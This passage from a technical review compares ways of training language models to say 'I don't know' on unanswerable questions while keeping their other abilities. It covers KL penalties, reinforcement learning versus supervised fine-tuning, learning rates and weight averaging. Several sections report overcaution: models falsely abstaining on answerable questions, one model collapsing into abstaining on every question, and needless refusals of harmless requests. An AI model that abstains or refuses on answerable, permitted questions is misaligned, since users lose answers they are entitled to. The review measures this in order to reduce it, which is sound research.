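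A value of β that works in one method may be far too strong or weak in another. For example, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. If one response in eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the difference in reward. A β of 0.1 then acts like 0.033 in the formula for the optimum. The best value also depends on whether the code sums or averages the penalty over a response's tokens, and on which prompts the penalty applies to.

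SEAT fixed γ at 1.0, and Kapoor and colleagues compared only training with and without the penalty. None of these abstention and confidence experiments varied β from zero upwards while measuring correct abstention, false abstention, mathematics and code together. None held β fixed while moving the penalty from unanswerable questions to answerable or ordinary ones. The argument for choosing carefully which prompts the penalty applies to therefore relies on mathematical reasoning and on results from related problems, such as those of Kaczér and colleagues.

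## Reinforcement learning and self-distillation on the model's own outputs

On-policy training uses outputs the model has just produced. Because the model already tends to write such text, this training may keep it close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, and so is a form of self-distillation in which a frozen copy of the model supplies target probabilities for each token the model writes. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is off-policy because it uses fixed text.

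### Why a model's own samples may change it less

Supervised training most strongly raises the scores of target tokens to which the model assigns low probability. A model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target token's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The magnitude is 0.1 for a target with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. Text from another author contains many low-probability word choices that are unrelated to the new skill, and the model has to learn those too. The model's own samples consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability.

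On-policy training may also keep the model closer to the original. Suppose that, when asked for the dog's prednisone dose, a model says the dog's weight is missing 18% of the time, says only "I don't know" 2% of the time, and invents a dose 80% of the time. If both kinds of abstention earn the reward, training can remove the invented doses and keep the 9:1 ratio between the abstentions. The divergence KL(p‖p₀) of the trained model p from the original p₀ is then ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. Supervised training with "I don't know" as the only target also makes the model always abstain on this question, but the divergence is ln(1/0.02) = 3.91.

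*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If we discard every incorrect response and rescale the probabilities of the rest, we get the always-correct distribution closest to the original, as measured by KL(p‖p₀). The paper also shows that a standard reinforcement learning method converges to the closest always-correct model, provided the possible models form a mathematically convenient family. Neural networks generally don't form such a family, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a particular model will follow it.

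### How much less reinforcement learning forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. The supervised runs used the same prompts, with worked answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. Because a single setting could favor either method by chance, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new-task performance and forgetting.

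As accuracy on the new task rose, the benchmark scores stayed almost constant with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a large drop in benchmark scores. Supervised training on chemistry gave the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not prevent it.

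Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers in an equation to reach a target. The supervised targets were correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They measured forgetting as the average drop across the other two tasks plus a set of mathematics problems and two safety tests. The table gives the gain on the trained task, then the drop elsewhere, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

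| Model and trained task | Supervised, gain / drop | GRPO, gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Some of the capability drops after supervised training probably reflect changed behaviour rather than lost skill. After supervised training on Countdown, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero. The model may have started treating every request as a puzzle, since a few thousand puzzles are unlikely to have erased everything it knew about conversation. After reinforcement learning on the same task, its win rate was 42.0%.

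Besides using the model's own samples, GRPO differs from supervised training in that it lowers the probability of bad responses and usually includes a KL penalty. Neither difference seems to explain why GRPO better preserves earlier abilities. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that learns only from correct samples preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, while a preference method that used fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers behaved like supervised training. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and got a similar trade-off in every case except Llama on IFEval.

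The samples also have to be regenerated during training. Chen and colleagues generated answers with the starting model, kept the correct ones, and trained on them with ordinary supervised learning. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 points after training on the larger model's answers and 0.3 points with GRPO. This is surprising, because the starting model's correct answers come from the nearby distribution that should limit forgetting under the theory. But the researchers drew only five responses per question and trained on them for two epochs, so the model may have memorised particular samples instead of learning the distribution. When they generated new answers at the start of each epoch, supervised training caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO.

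This matters for abstention fine-tuning because the usual supervised recipe also generates its targets for answerable questions once, before training, and its "I don't know" targets often don't come from the model. Regenerating the data every epoch would take much less compute than sampling at every step, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on abstention.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

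Shenfeld and colleagues propose a law that the divergence KL(p₀‖p), measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. They developed it by training a small image network to label even digits with any even digit and odd digits with any odd digit. Because many labellings are correct, they could train the network towards solutions close to or far from its original behaviour, then test how well it still recognised clothing. A quadratic curve in the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58%. Supervised training on the closest correct labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

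The fit was looser for language models, at 71%, and later work has further weakened the evidence for the law. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so a straight-line fit explains 27% of the variation. Divergence clearly separated GRPO from supervised training, and was at least seven times smaller after GRPO in every comparison, but it was much worse at ranking the supervised runs by forgetting. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on MMLU, using its own answers produced a divergence of 3.0 and a 14.0-point drop, while using the larger model's answers produced a divergence of 9.2 and an 11.9-point drop.

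*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one data set but often a negative one on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation is based on only six runs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that the divergence does not fully predict forgetting. In its experiments on scientific questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than supervised training did, but learned the task more slowly.

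The law may fit abstention especially badly. A model that used to guess has to change its predictions greatly on unanswerable questions, so successful training produces a large divergence on those questions even if it changes nothing else.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that keeping a model close to its old predictions on the current task protects an earlier task only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when they moved the new behaviour far from anything the model already did. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model can lose the ability to solve some problems in the same subject it is being trained on. Replaying the model's earlier successful solutions reduced these losses.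 The choice of reward also matters. In truthfulness training of Qwen3-8B, one reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by more than 12 points.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning with the same abstention labels

An and Xu provide a rare comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for abstention. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel, a set of factual fill-in-the-blank questions, and tested it on three other question sets. One supervised run and one reinforcement learning run used the same training data, with labels based on semantic entropy. Their own method, FiSCoRe, samples ten responses, each with an answer and the word "sure" or "unsure". It rewards "sure" when at least five of the ten answers agree and "unsure" when fewer do, and adds a reward for correct answers. "Unsure" counts as an abstention. The table gives the share of all questions answered correctly.

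| Training | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 68.4% | 37.1% | 65.3% |
| Supervised, entropy labels | 45.9% | 24.0% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| GRPO, entropy labels | 35.1% | 47.3% | 13.0% | 46.4% |
| FiSCoRe | 59.4% | 61.7% | 21.7% | 52.4% |

The supervised model did better than the GRPO model on ParaRel but far worse on TriviaQA and SciQ. Its combined score for the precision and coverage of its abstentions on TriviaQA was also lower, at 50.7 against 60.2, so better abstention did not offset its worse performance there. Reinforcement learning seems to have caused less false abstention on unfamiliar questions, but it still reduced accuracy a great deal.

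### Rewards and ablations in Abstain-R1

Abstain-R1 combines off-policy and on-policy training. Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,600 worked responses from DeepSeek-V3, split roughly evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then trained it with GRPO for 100 steps on competition mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, using a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001).

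Declining an answerable question scored −1, while declining an unanswerable one scored 0.3, or 1 with the right reason. Any response in the required format scored another point. A 3-billion-parameter model checked the stated reason against a reference. It was stricter than the stronger model o4-mini. In a sample of 174 reasons, it rejected 94 that o4-mini accepted and accepted only two that o4-mini rejected.

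The next table shows the results on Abstain-Test, which covers mathematics, medicine, general knowledge and other subjects.

| Training | Answerable questions correct | False abstention | Unanswerable questions declined | Declined with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Starting model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
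| Supervised training only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Longer supervised training | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No supervised stage | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No reward for the right reason | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No unanswerable data | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| False-abstention penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
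| No false-abstention penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 learns to abstain without sacrificing answerable questions, since its accuracy rose by 8.4 points. A more revealing comparison is with a similar run trained without unanswerable data, which reached 67.5% accuracy, 10.3 points higher than Abstain-R1. Abstain-R1 falsely abstained on about 20 more of every 100 answerable questions than this control, and roughly half of those extra abstentions replaced correct answers. The control may also have had more solvable problems to learn from.

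The gain over the starting model is concentrated in mathematics, the subject of the reinforcement learning.

| Subject | Answerable questions correct | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46.6 → 71.2% | 4.5 → 0.4% |
| Biology | 55.0 → 67.0% | 34.0 → 25.0% |
| Medicine | 39.0 → 43.0% | 5.0 → 11.0% |
| Reading comprehension | 52.5 → 54.0% | 23.5 → 29.0% |
| Fact-checking | 28.0 → 24.5% | 47.0 → 50.0% |
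| World knowledge | 42.5 → 37.0% | 21.5 → 39.0% |
| Ethics | 95.0 → 87.0% | 0.0 → 8.0% |

False abstention nearly doubled in world knowledge. Accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from 54% to 61%, so the lower score came from abstention rather than forgotten facts. False abstention also matches the whole eight-point drop in ethics. The solvable problems in the training mixture protected mathematics much better than they protected subjects the mixture left out.

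Removing the penalty for false abstention shows how much the reward contributes. Let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable, c the chance of solving it if it is answerable, a the average reward for a correct abstention, and d the penalty for a false one. Abstaining earns more when

u / (1 − u) > (c + d) / a.

If c is 0.5 and a is 0.87, which corresponds to giving the right reason about 81% of the time, the model should abstain when u exceeds 63% with the full penalty, or 37% without it. As expected, false abstention rose from 20.4% to 36.2%, and accuracy fell to 46.1%, below the starting model's.

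That run also complicates the case for on-policy training. Without the penalty, the reinforcement learning model declined about as many unanswerable questions as the model with longer supervised training and was about as accurate, but it falsely abstained more often. The longer supervised run used the reinforcement learning questions for the same number of iterations, with worked responses from DeepSeek-V3. Abstain-R1's advantage over that run therefore depended heavily on the penalty, and sampling from the model was not enough to produce it. However, the supervised loss has no equally direct way to add a penalty for false abstention.

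The researchers chose the supervised checkpoint by its performance on part of Abstain-Test, so the later results may look slightly better than they would on new questions. Putting five examples in the prompt, with no training, also achieved most of the increase in correct abstention. A developer who only uses abstention in some applications could do this without changing the model's weights.

Abstain-R1 kept its accuracy on the MMLU questions in a separate test, with 57.7% against 56.7% before training.

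### The size of the abstention reward

Small changes in the abstention reward can make a cautious model useless. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO and LoRA to train two models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and r for "I don't know".

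An answer with probability c of being correct earns c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 on average. The model should therefore abstain when this is less than r, the reward for abstaining, which happens when c is below (1 + r)/2. The table lists this threshold with the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward r | Abstain below | Granite-3.3-2B, correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B, correct / wrong / abstained |
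|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

An abstention reward of −0.5 never makes abstaining worthwhile, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. At higher abstention rewards, Granite collapsed completely into abstention. Before training, it answered 46.8% of the questions correctly when forced to choose, so answering everything would earn about −0.06 per question, less than always abstaining would earn at r = 0 or 0.3. Qwen's initial accuracy was 67.5%, which would earn 0.35, slightly more than 0.3. A reward that suits one model can therefore make a weaker one collapse. Granite's collapse fits the runaway abstention that Che and colleagues found when hard questions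 made answering not worthwhile overall.

The test set had only about 100 questions, so the standard error is around 5 points. The collapse is much larger than that, but the small differences between the first two Qwen rows mean little.

Reinforcement learning failed in a different way on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite initially abstained 0.03% of the time. With eight samples per question, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention, so training had almost no abstentions to reward. After training with r = −0.25, Granite never abstained in the test, although its share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%.

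Jha and colleagues tried teaching abstention with supervised data before reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, the model abstained on 44.4% of the problems and answered 21.3% correctly. It was right on only 39% of the problems it attempted, down from 46% before training. Its accuracy on those problems should have risen if it had learned to skip the hard ones, so the training seems to have damaged its mathematical ability rather than made it too cautious. In another version, they replaced a random 30% of the answers, and the model was right on 57% of the problems it attempted. A supervised first stage can supply the abstentions that reinforcement learning needs, but it can also do harm that reinforcement learning does not repair.

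### Self-distillation from an abstention prompt

In self-distillation, the model does not have to discover abstentions by chance, because a teacher gives feedback on every token. The teacher is usually a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's demonstration and trained the model to match the teacher on the model's own outputs. This method produced higher accuracy on new tasks than supervised training, with much less forgetting.

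*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than GRPO in a programming experiment. With supervised training on the same teacher's successful responses, the model learned less and forgot more, which again suggests that using the model's own outputs helps.

The teacher also limits what self-distillation can achieve. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) analyses a simplified model of reasoning in which self-distillation retains some of the starting model's errors, while supervised training can remove them but overwrites earlier skills. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that, if forgetting increases with KL divergence, there is additional forgetting when the teacher's distribution of successful or unsuccessful responses differs from the starting model's.

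In AbstentionOPSD, Li and Gu give the frozen teacher only a two-sentence instruction, to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. Their main experiment trains on a single question, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The question says that the price drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes but omits the initial price. Training repeats these steps ten times:

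1. Sample 32 responses from the model, without the instruction.
2. Give each response to the frozen teacher, with the instruction, and compute the teacher's probabilities for every next token.
3. Update all the model's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is

L = E[(1/T) Σ KL(p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p₀(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))].

Here x is the question, c the instruction, y a response sampled from the model, and T its length in tokens. The sum runs over the tokens, and E averages over the sampled responses. Dividing by T stops long responses from dominating. The formula resembles an ordinary KL penalty, except that the reference model's prompt also includes c, so the penalty encourages abstention instead of resisting it.

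The results for Qwen3-4B come from 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science.

| Method | Answerable questions correct | False abstention | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| 1,120 mixed questions | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
| 672 unanswerable questions | 89.1% | 1.2% | 83.4% |
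| One unanswerable question | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

Training on mixed questions brought the model close to its teacher. Training on the payphone question alone made it abstain much more often than the teacher, both correctly and falsely. The loss on that question doesn't directly keep the model at the teacher's level on other questions.

When Li and Gu restored the missing price, the same training no longer increased abstention. The earlier increase therefore came from the missing information, not from the ten updates or the subject of payphones.

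### Testing the claim of no collateral damage

Li and Gu say that this training leaves deduction and safety refusal unharmed. Part of their evidence is a comparison of gradients, the directions in which a small weight change affects a loss most. They measured the cosine between the gradient for the payphone question and other gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.81 with the gradient for unseen unanswerable questions, 0.05 with one for correct solutions to solvable mathematics problems, and −0.03 with one for safety refusals.

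A small descent step of size η along the payphone gradient g changes the loss on solutions by about −η g · h, where h is the gradient of that loss. This change is small when the cosine between g and h is near zero. But the approximation only holds for small steps, and the optimiser rescales each weight's update, so the weights may not move along g. Li and Gu report that the actual weight changes also stayed nearly perpendicular to h during training, which partly addresses this problem. However, the loss measures how well the model predicts correct solutions on average, and does not directly measure whether the model gives a solution at all.

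The test results show some damage to that decision. After training, the model answered 296 of the 340 answerable questions correctly, down from 308. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points, so the 3.5-point fall could be chance. The increase in false abstention, from none to 11 questions, is more convincing, because 11 changes in the same direction would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time. Wrong or unfinished responses rose only from 32 to 33, so false abstention can explain nearly the whole fall. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with accuracy down from 92.1% to 89.1% and false abstention up from zero to 2.6%.

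Other training questions did more harm. Training on a question that began with bananas and ended by asking how many children lived in a county lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on answerable questions by 10.3 points, to 80.3%, and raised false abstention to 6.8%. The drop in accuracy is nearly four times its standard error. Training on a request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, gave 91.5% accuracy and 0.6% false abstention, and the model still declined 76.2% of unanswerable questions. The payphone question was one of the safer choices among those that taught abstention well, but a developer could not have known this without testing.

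The test set also favours abstention, because 54% of its questions are unanswerable. Training on the single question scored 9.4 points higher than mixed training on unanswerable questions and 2.9 points lower on answerable ones. If success on either kind of question counts equally, mixed training is better whenever fewer than about 24% of users' questions are unanswerable. Training on the 672 unanswerable questions looks like a better compromise than either, though that result comes from a single run.

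Of the 340 answerable questions, 261 were about mathematics, 39 about history and 40 about graduate-level science. Li and Gu warn that longer training on one question gradually increases false abstention on difficult science questions, where a lack of knowledge can resemble a missing premise. Neither their tests nor their gradient comparisons covered coding, creative writing, general instruction following or recall of obscure facts.

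## Learning rate, training length and weight averaging

Besides the data and objective, developers choose how large each weight update is, how many updates to make, and whether to keep the whole change afterwards. These settings can affect capability loss as much as the choice of method does.

### How far training moves the weights

Each training step changes the weights by the learning rate η times an update computed from the current batch. After T steps, the weights are

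θ_T = θ₀ − η(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T),

where θ₀ is the starting weights and u₁ to u_T are the updates. Adam and its variants, the usual optimisers for language models, rescale the updates so that each weight typically moves by about η or less in a step. Its total movement is therefore at most about ηT.

The actual distance depends on how consistently the updates move a weight in the same direction. If they all do, the weight moves by about ηT. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical distance is only η√T. For example, 100 steps at a learning rate of 5e-6 and 500 steps at 1e-6 both move a weight by 0.0005 if every update has the same direction. With random directions, the weight typically moves by 0.00005 in the first run and 0.000022 in the second. The model can learn just as much from what the examples have in common in the second run, with less than half the random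 drift, but training takes five times as many steps.

A comparison of two methods can therefore mislead if researchers don't tune the learning rate and number of steps for each. One method may look safe only because it barely changed the model. Researchers can tune each method separately, as Biderman and colleagues did for LoRA and full fine-tuning, or compare checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) that score equally on the new task. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports using learning rates between 2e-7 and 1e-6, partly because small steps make it easier to find checkpoints with matching scores.

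### Domain training at different learning rates

The most direct evidence on learning rates comes from training models for specialised domains, not from abstention training. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fully fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters at rates between 5e-7 and 2e-5. The data sets included MedCalc, where the model calculates medical scores from patient notes, and ESCI, where it judges how well a product matches a shopper's search. MedCalc's 10,100 training examples include worked reasoning. The general score is the average of IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, excluding any benchmark on which the starting model scored below 50%.

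The table shows what happened on MedCalc when the learning rate rose from 1e-6 to 5e-6.

| Model | MedCalc accuracy | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 → 54.6% | 62.0 → 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 → 57.8% | 78.4 → 54.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 → 55.1% | 67.3 → 26.6% |

On average, the higher rate raised the MedCalc score by 2.4 points and lowered the general score by 31 points. The researchers chose each checkpoint by its MedCalc accuracy alone, so an earlier checkpoint might have kept more general ability. The low-rate runs were not short, since Gemma3-4B at 1e-6 took about 12 passes through the data to reach its best MedCalc score.

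The best learning rate varied with the task. When the ESCI targets contained only a label, with no reasoning, 5e-6 did about as well as 1e-6. When DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a coding model, trained on 395,000 mathematics examples, 5e-6 gave the best trade-off and 5e-7 was too low for the model to learn the task well. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU showed less damage at 5e-6 than mathematics and coding tests did.

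Lin, Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If training improves the model's predictions on the new data by Δ, using steps of effective size λ, its predictions on general data get worse by at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so some loss remains possible however small the steps are. The formula gives an upper limit under a simplified model of training, so it does not show that the actual loss must fall with the learning rate.

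They also derive that the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens (tokens the model gives a low probability) per example. With a quarter as many hard tokens, the safe step would be twice as large. This could explain why the label-only data tolerated a higher rate. Abstention training might tolerate a higher rate too, since "I don't know" is also short. But the same few tokens recur across thousands of examples, and the formula does not account for how that repetition might spread abstention to other prompts.

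### Giving hard tokens less weight

The same analysis suggests reducing the influence of hard tokens. Lin, Wang and colleagues do this with token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which multiplies each token's loss by a weight:

L = (1/N) Σ wₜ(−log pₜ), with wₜ = max(pₜ^(1/τ), 0.01).

Here pₜ is the model's current probability for target token t, N is the number of target tokens in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the weight falls for hard tokens. For each batch, τ is the median of the examples' average losses. The method recomputes the weights at every step but treats them as constants when calculating the gradient.

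Suppose τ is 0.5, so the weight is p². An easy token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and a hard one with probability 0.1 gets 0.01. In ordinary training, the gradients on their scores have magnitudes of 0.1 and 0.9, so the hard token has nine times the influence. TALR multiplies these by the weights, giving 0.081 and 0.009, which reverses the ratio. As the model learns a hard token, the token's probability and weight both rise.

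The next table compares TALR with other methods on MedCalc, averaged over the same three models. L2 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the current and starting weights. FLOW gives each whole example a fixed weight before training begins.

| Method | MedCalc at 1e-6 | General at 1e-6 | MedCalc at 5e-6 | General at 5e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4% | 69.2% | 55.8% | 38.1% |
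| L2 regularisation | 50.6% | 69.7% | 55.5% | 39.5% |
| LoRA | 18.1% | 49.0% | 26.6% | 48.3% |
| Weight averaging | 19.8% | 72.7% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| FLOW | 46.9% | 69.2% | 55.3% | 45.0% |
| TALR | 50.1% | 71.7% | 54.2% | 50.2% |

Lowering the learning rate preserved more general capability than TALR did. At a learning rate of 5e-6, TALR raised the general score by 12 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered MedCalc accuracy by less than two. But ordinary fine-tuning at 1e-6 nearly matched that MedCalc accuracy, with a general score 19 points higher. At 1e-6, TALR raised the general score by 2.5 points but lowered MedCalc accuracy by 3.3.

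The LoRA comparison can mislead because the learning rate was not tuned for each method. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and here it learned little of the task at either rate. Its general average is also suspect, because Gemma scored exactly 12.41% at both rates, which looks more like a formatting or scoring failure than gradual forgetting. On the two Qwen models, LoRA's general score at a learning rate of 5e-6 was 66%, compared with 44% for ordinary fine-tuning.

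In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 made almost no difference at any of three learning rates. Riemer and colleagues found that the same weight nearly halved capability loss, but they trained LoRA adapters on much smaller data sets.

Other work supports the idea that hard tokens cause much of the damage. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that leaving hard tokens out of the loss protected performance on other tasks about as well as training on text generated by a language model. In abstention training, however, hard tokens may be the ones the model needs to learn. If the "I" of "I don't know" starts with a probability of 5%, TALR with τ = 0.5 gives it the minimum weight of 0.01. If "know" has a probability of 90% after "I don't", it gets 81 times as much weight, even though the first token determines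 whether the model abstains.

A method that also accounts for the model's uncertainty might suit abstention better. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives less weight to tokens where the model's predictions have low entropy, meaning that a few continuations hold most of the probability. It is designed for "confident conflicts", where the target contradicts a confident prediction. Abstention targets would keep most of their weight on questions where the model spreads probability over several answers, provided that this spread appears at the first token. But the method would also weaken training on confident errors, which are often the ones developers most want to remove.

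### Learning rates in honesty training

Two experiments on full fine-tuning for honesty fit the pattern in the domain results. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 1e-6 and found little loss of helpfulness. In the pinpoint-tuning experiments, full fine-tuning against sycophancy began at a learning rate of 5e-6 and lowered the GSM8K score by 8.6 points. Both experiments fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference.

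The learning rate is a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The abstention data were single trivia questions, while the sycophancy data were whole conversations. The number of training steps also differed, as did the tests, since Yang and colleagues did not report GSM8K scores. A convincing test would vary only the learning rate and compare the runs at equal rates of correct and false abstention.

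*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cites the abstention results as evidence that full fine-tuning can harm question answering, and uses rank-8 LoRA instead. A lower learning rate might also have limited the harm.

### How long to train

More training does not always strengthen the intended behaviour. Wei and colleagues trained three Flan-PaLM models to reduce sycophancy for up to 2,000 steps. On the absurd sums, behaviour changed most in the first 500 steps and then stayed roughly constant. On questions of opinion, sycophancy fell noticeably only during the first 1,000 steps, then gradually began to rise. They recommend stopping after 500 to 1,000 steps and suggest that the synthetic examples are simple enough to learn quickly.

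These numbers don't transfer directly to other experiments, because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate and batch size. A developer who lowers the learning rate by a factor of five may need several times as many steps to teach the same behaviour. The test tracked only sycophancy over time, so it does not show when general capabilities began to fall.

Different abilities can decline at different times. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B to produce responses that a reward model rated as more helpful and harmless. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while common-sense reasoning improved before it declined. A developer who tracked only common-sense reasoning would have missed the early losses in the other two abilities.

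### Averaging the starting and tuned weights

Weight averaging keeps only part of the change after training:

θ_average = (1 − a) × θ₀ + a × θ_tuned.

If a weight is 0.80 in the starting model and 0.90 in the tuned one, a = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.82. Setting a = 0 gives the starting model, and a = 1 gives the fully tuned one. The developer can try other values of a without further training. For LoRA, averaging means multiplying the adapter's contribution by a.

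If the averaged weights lie a fraction a of the way from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, the averaged model's behaviour need not lie the same fraction of the way between theirs. If the starting weights are close to the best possible for general tasks, a small move away from them does damage roughly proportional to the square of the distance, so going halfway does about a quarter of the damage of going all the way. Abstention may follow a different curve. Suppose the log-odds of abstaining on some question rise from −3 to 3 during training and change in proportion to a.

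| a | Chance of abstaining | Share of the full damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 64% |
| 1 | 95% | 100% |

In this example, a model with a = 0.8 keeps most of the abstention and avoids about a third of the damage, while a model with a = 0.2 suffers little damage but hardly learns to abstain. Real models won't follow these curves exactly, so developers have to test several values.

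In 2023 experiments, Lin, Lin and colleagues compared weight averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and distillation from the starting model. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all of them. It also beat replay on two of three groups of benchmarks, even with four times as much replay data as new data. That replay data covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, which may be why it protected so little.

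They then gave different layers different values of a. Averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the reward and the general benchmark scores. Their full method splits the model into three parts and searches for the values of a that give the highest reward while keeping their mean fixed. With a mean of 0.2, it raised Zephyr-7B-β's AlpacaEval win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. They also recommend 0.2 as a general setting, which by their formula keeps only a fifth of the change. That value suited training for helpfulness, but the example above suggests that abstention may need a higher one.

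The main comparison did not include a lower learning rate as an alternative to weight averaging. In the MedCalc experiments, averaging after training at a learning rate of 5e-6 gave 40.1% on MedCalc and a general score of 64.4%, and ordinary fine-tuning at 1e-6 scored higher on both. However, the averaging result comes from only one setting, and giving the tuned weights a larger share of the average might have improved the MedCalc score.

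The closest evidence on abstention concerns safety refusals. *Merge to Learn* (2024) compares continued fine-tuning and retraining with training a skill separately and then merging the weights. At the same level of general skill, the merged models refused far fewer harmless requests than the others. Changing the merging weight traded general skill against needless refusals. Two more complex methods of merging did no better than a weighted average.

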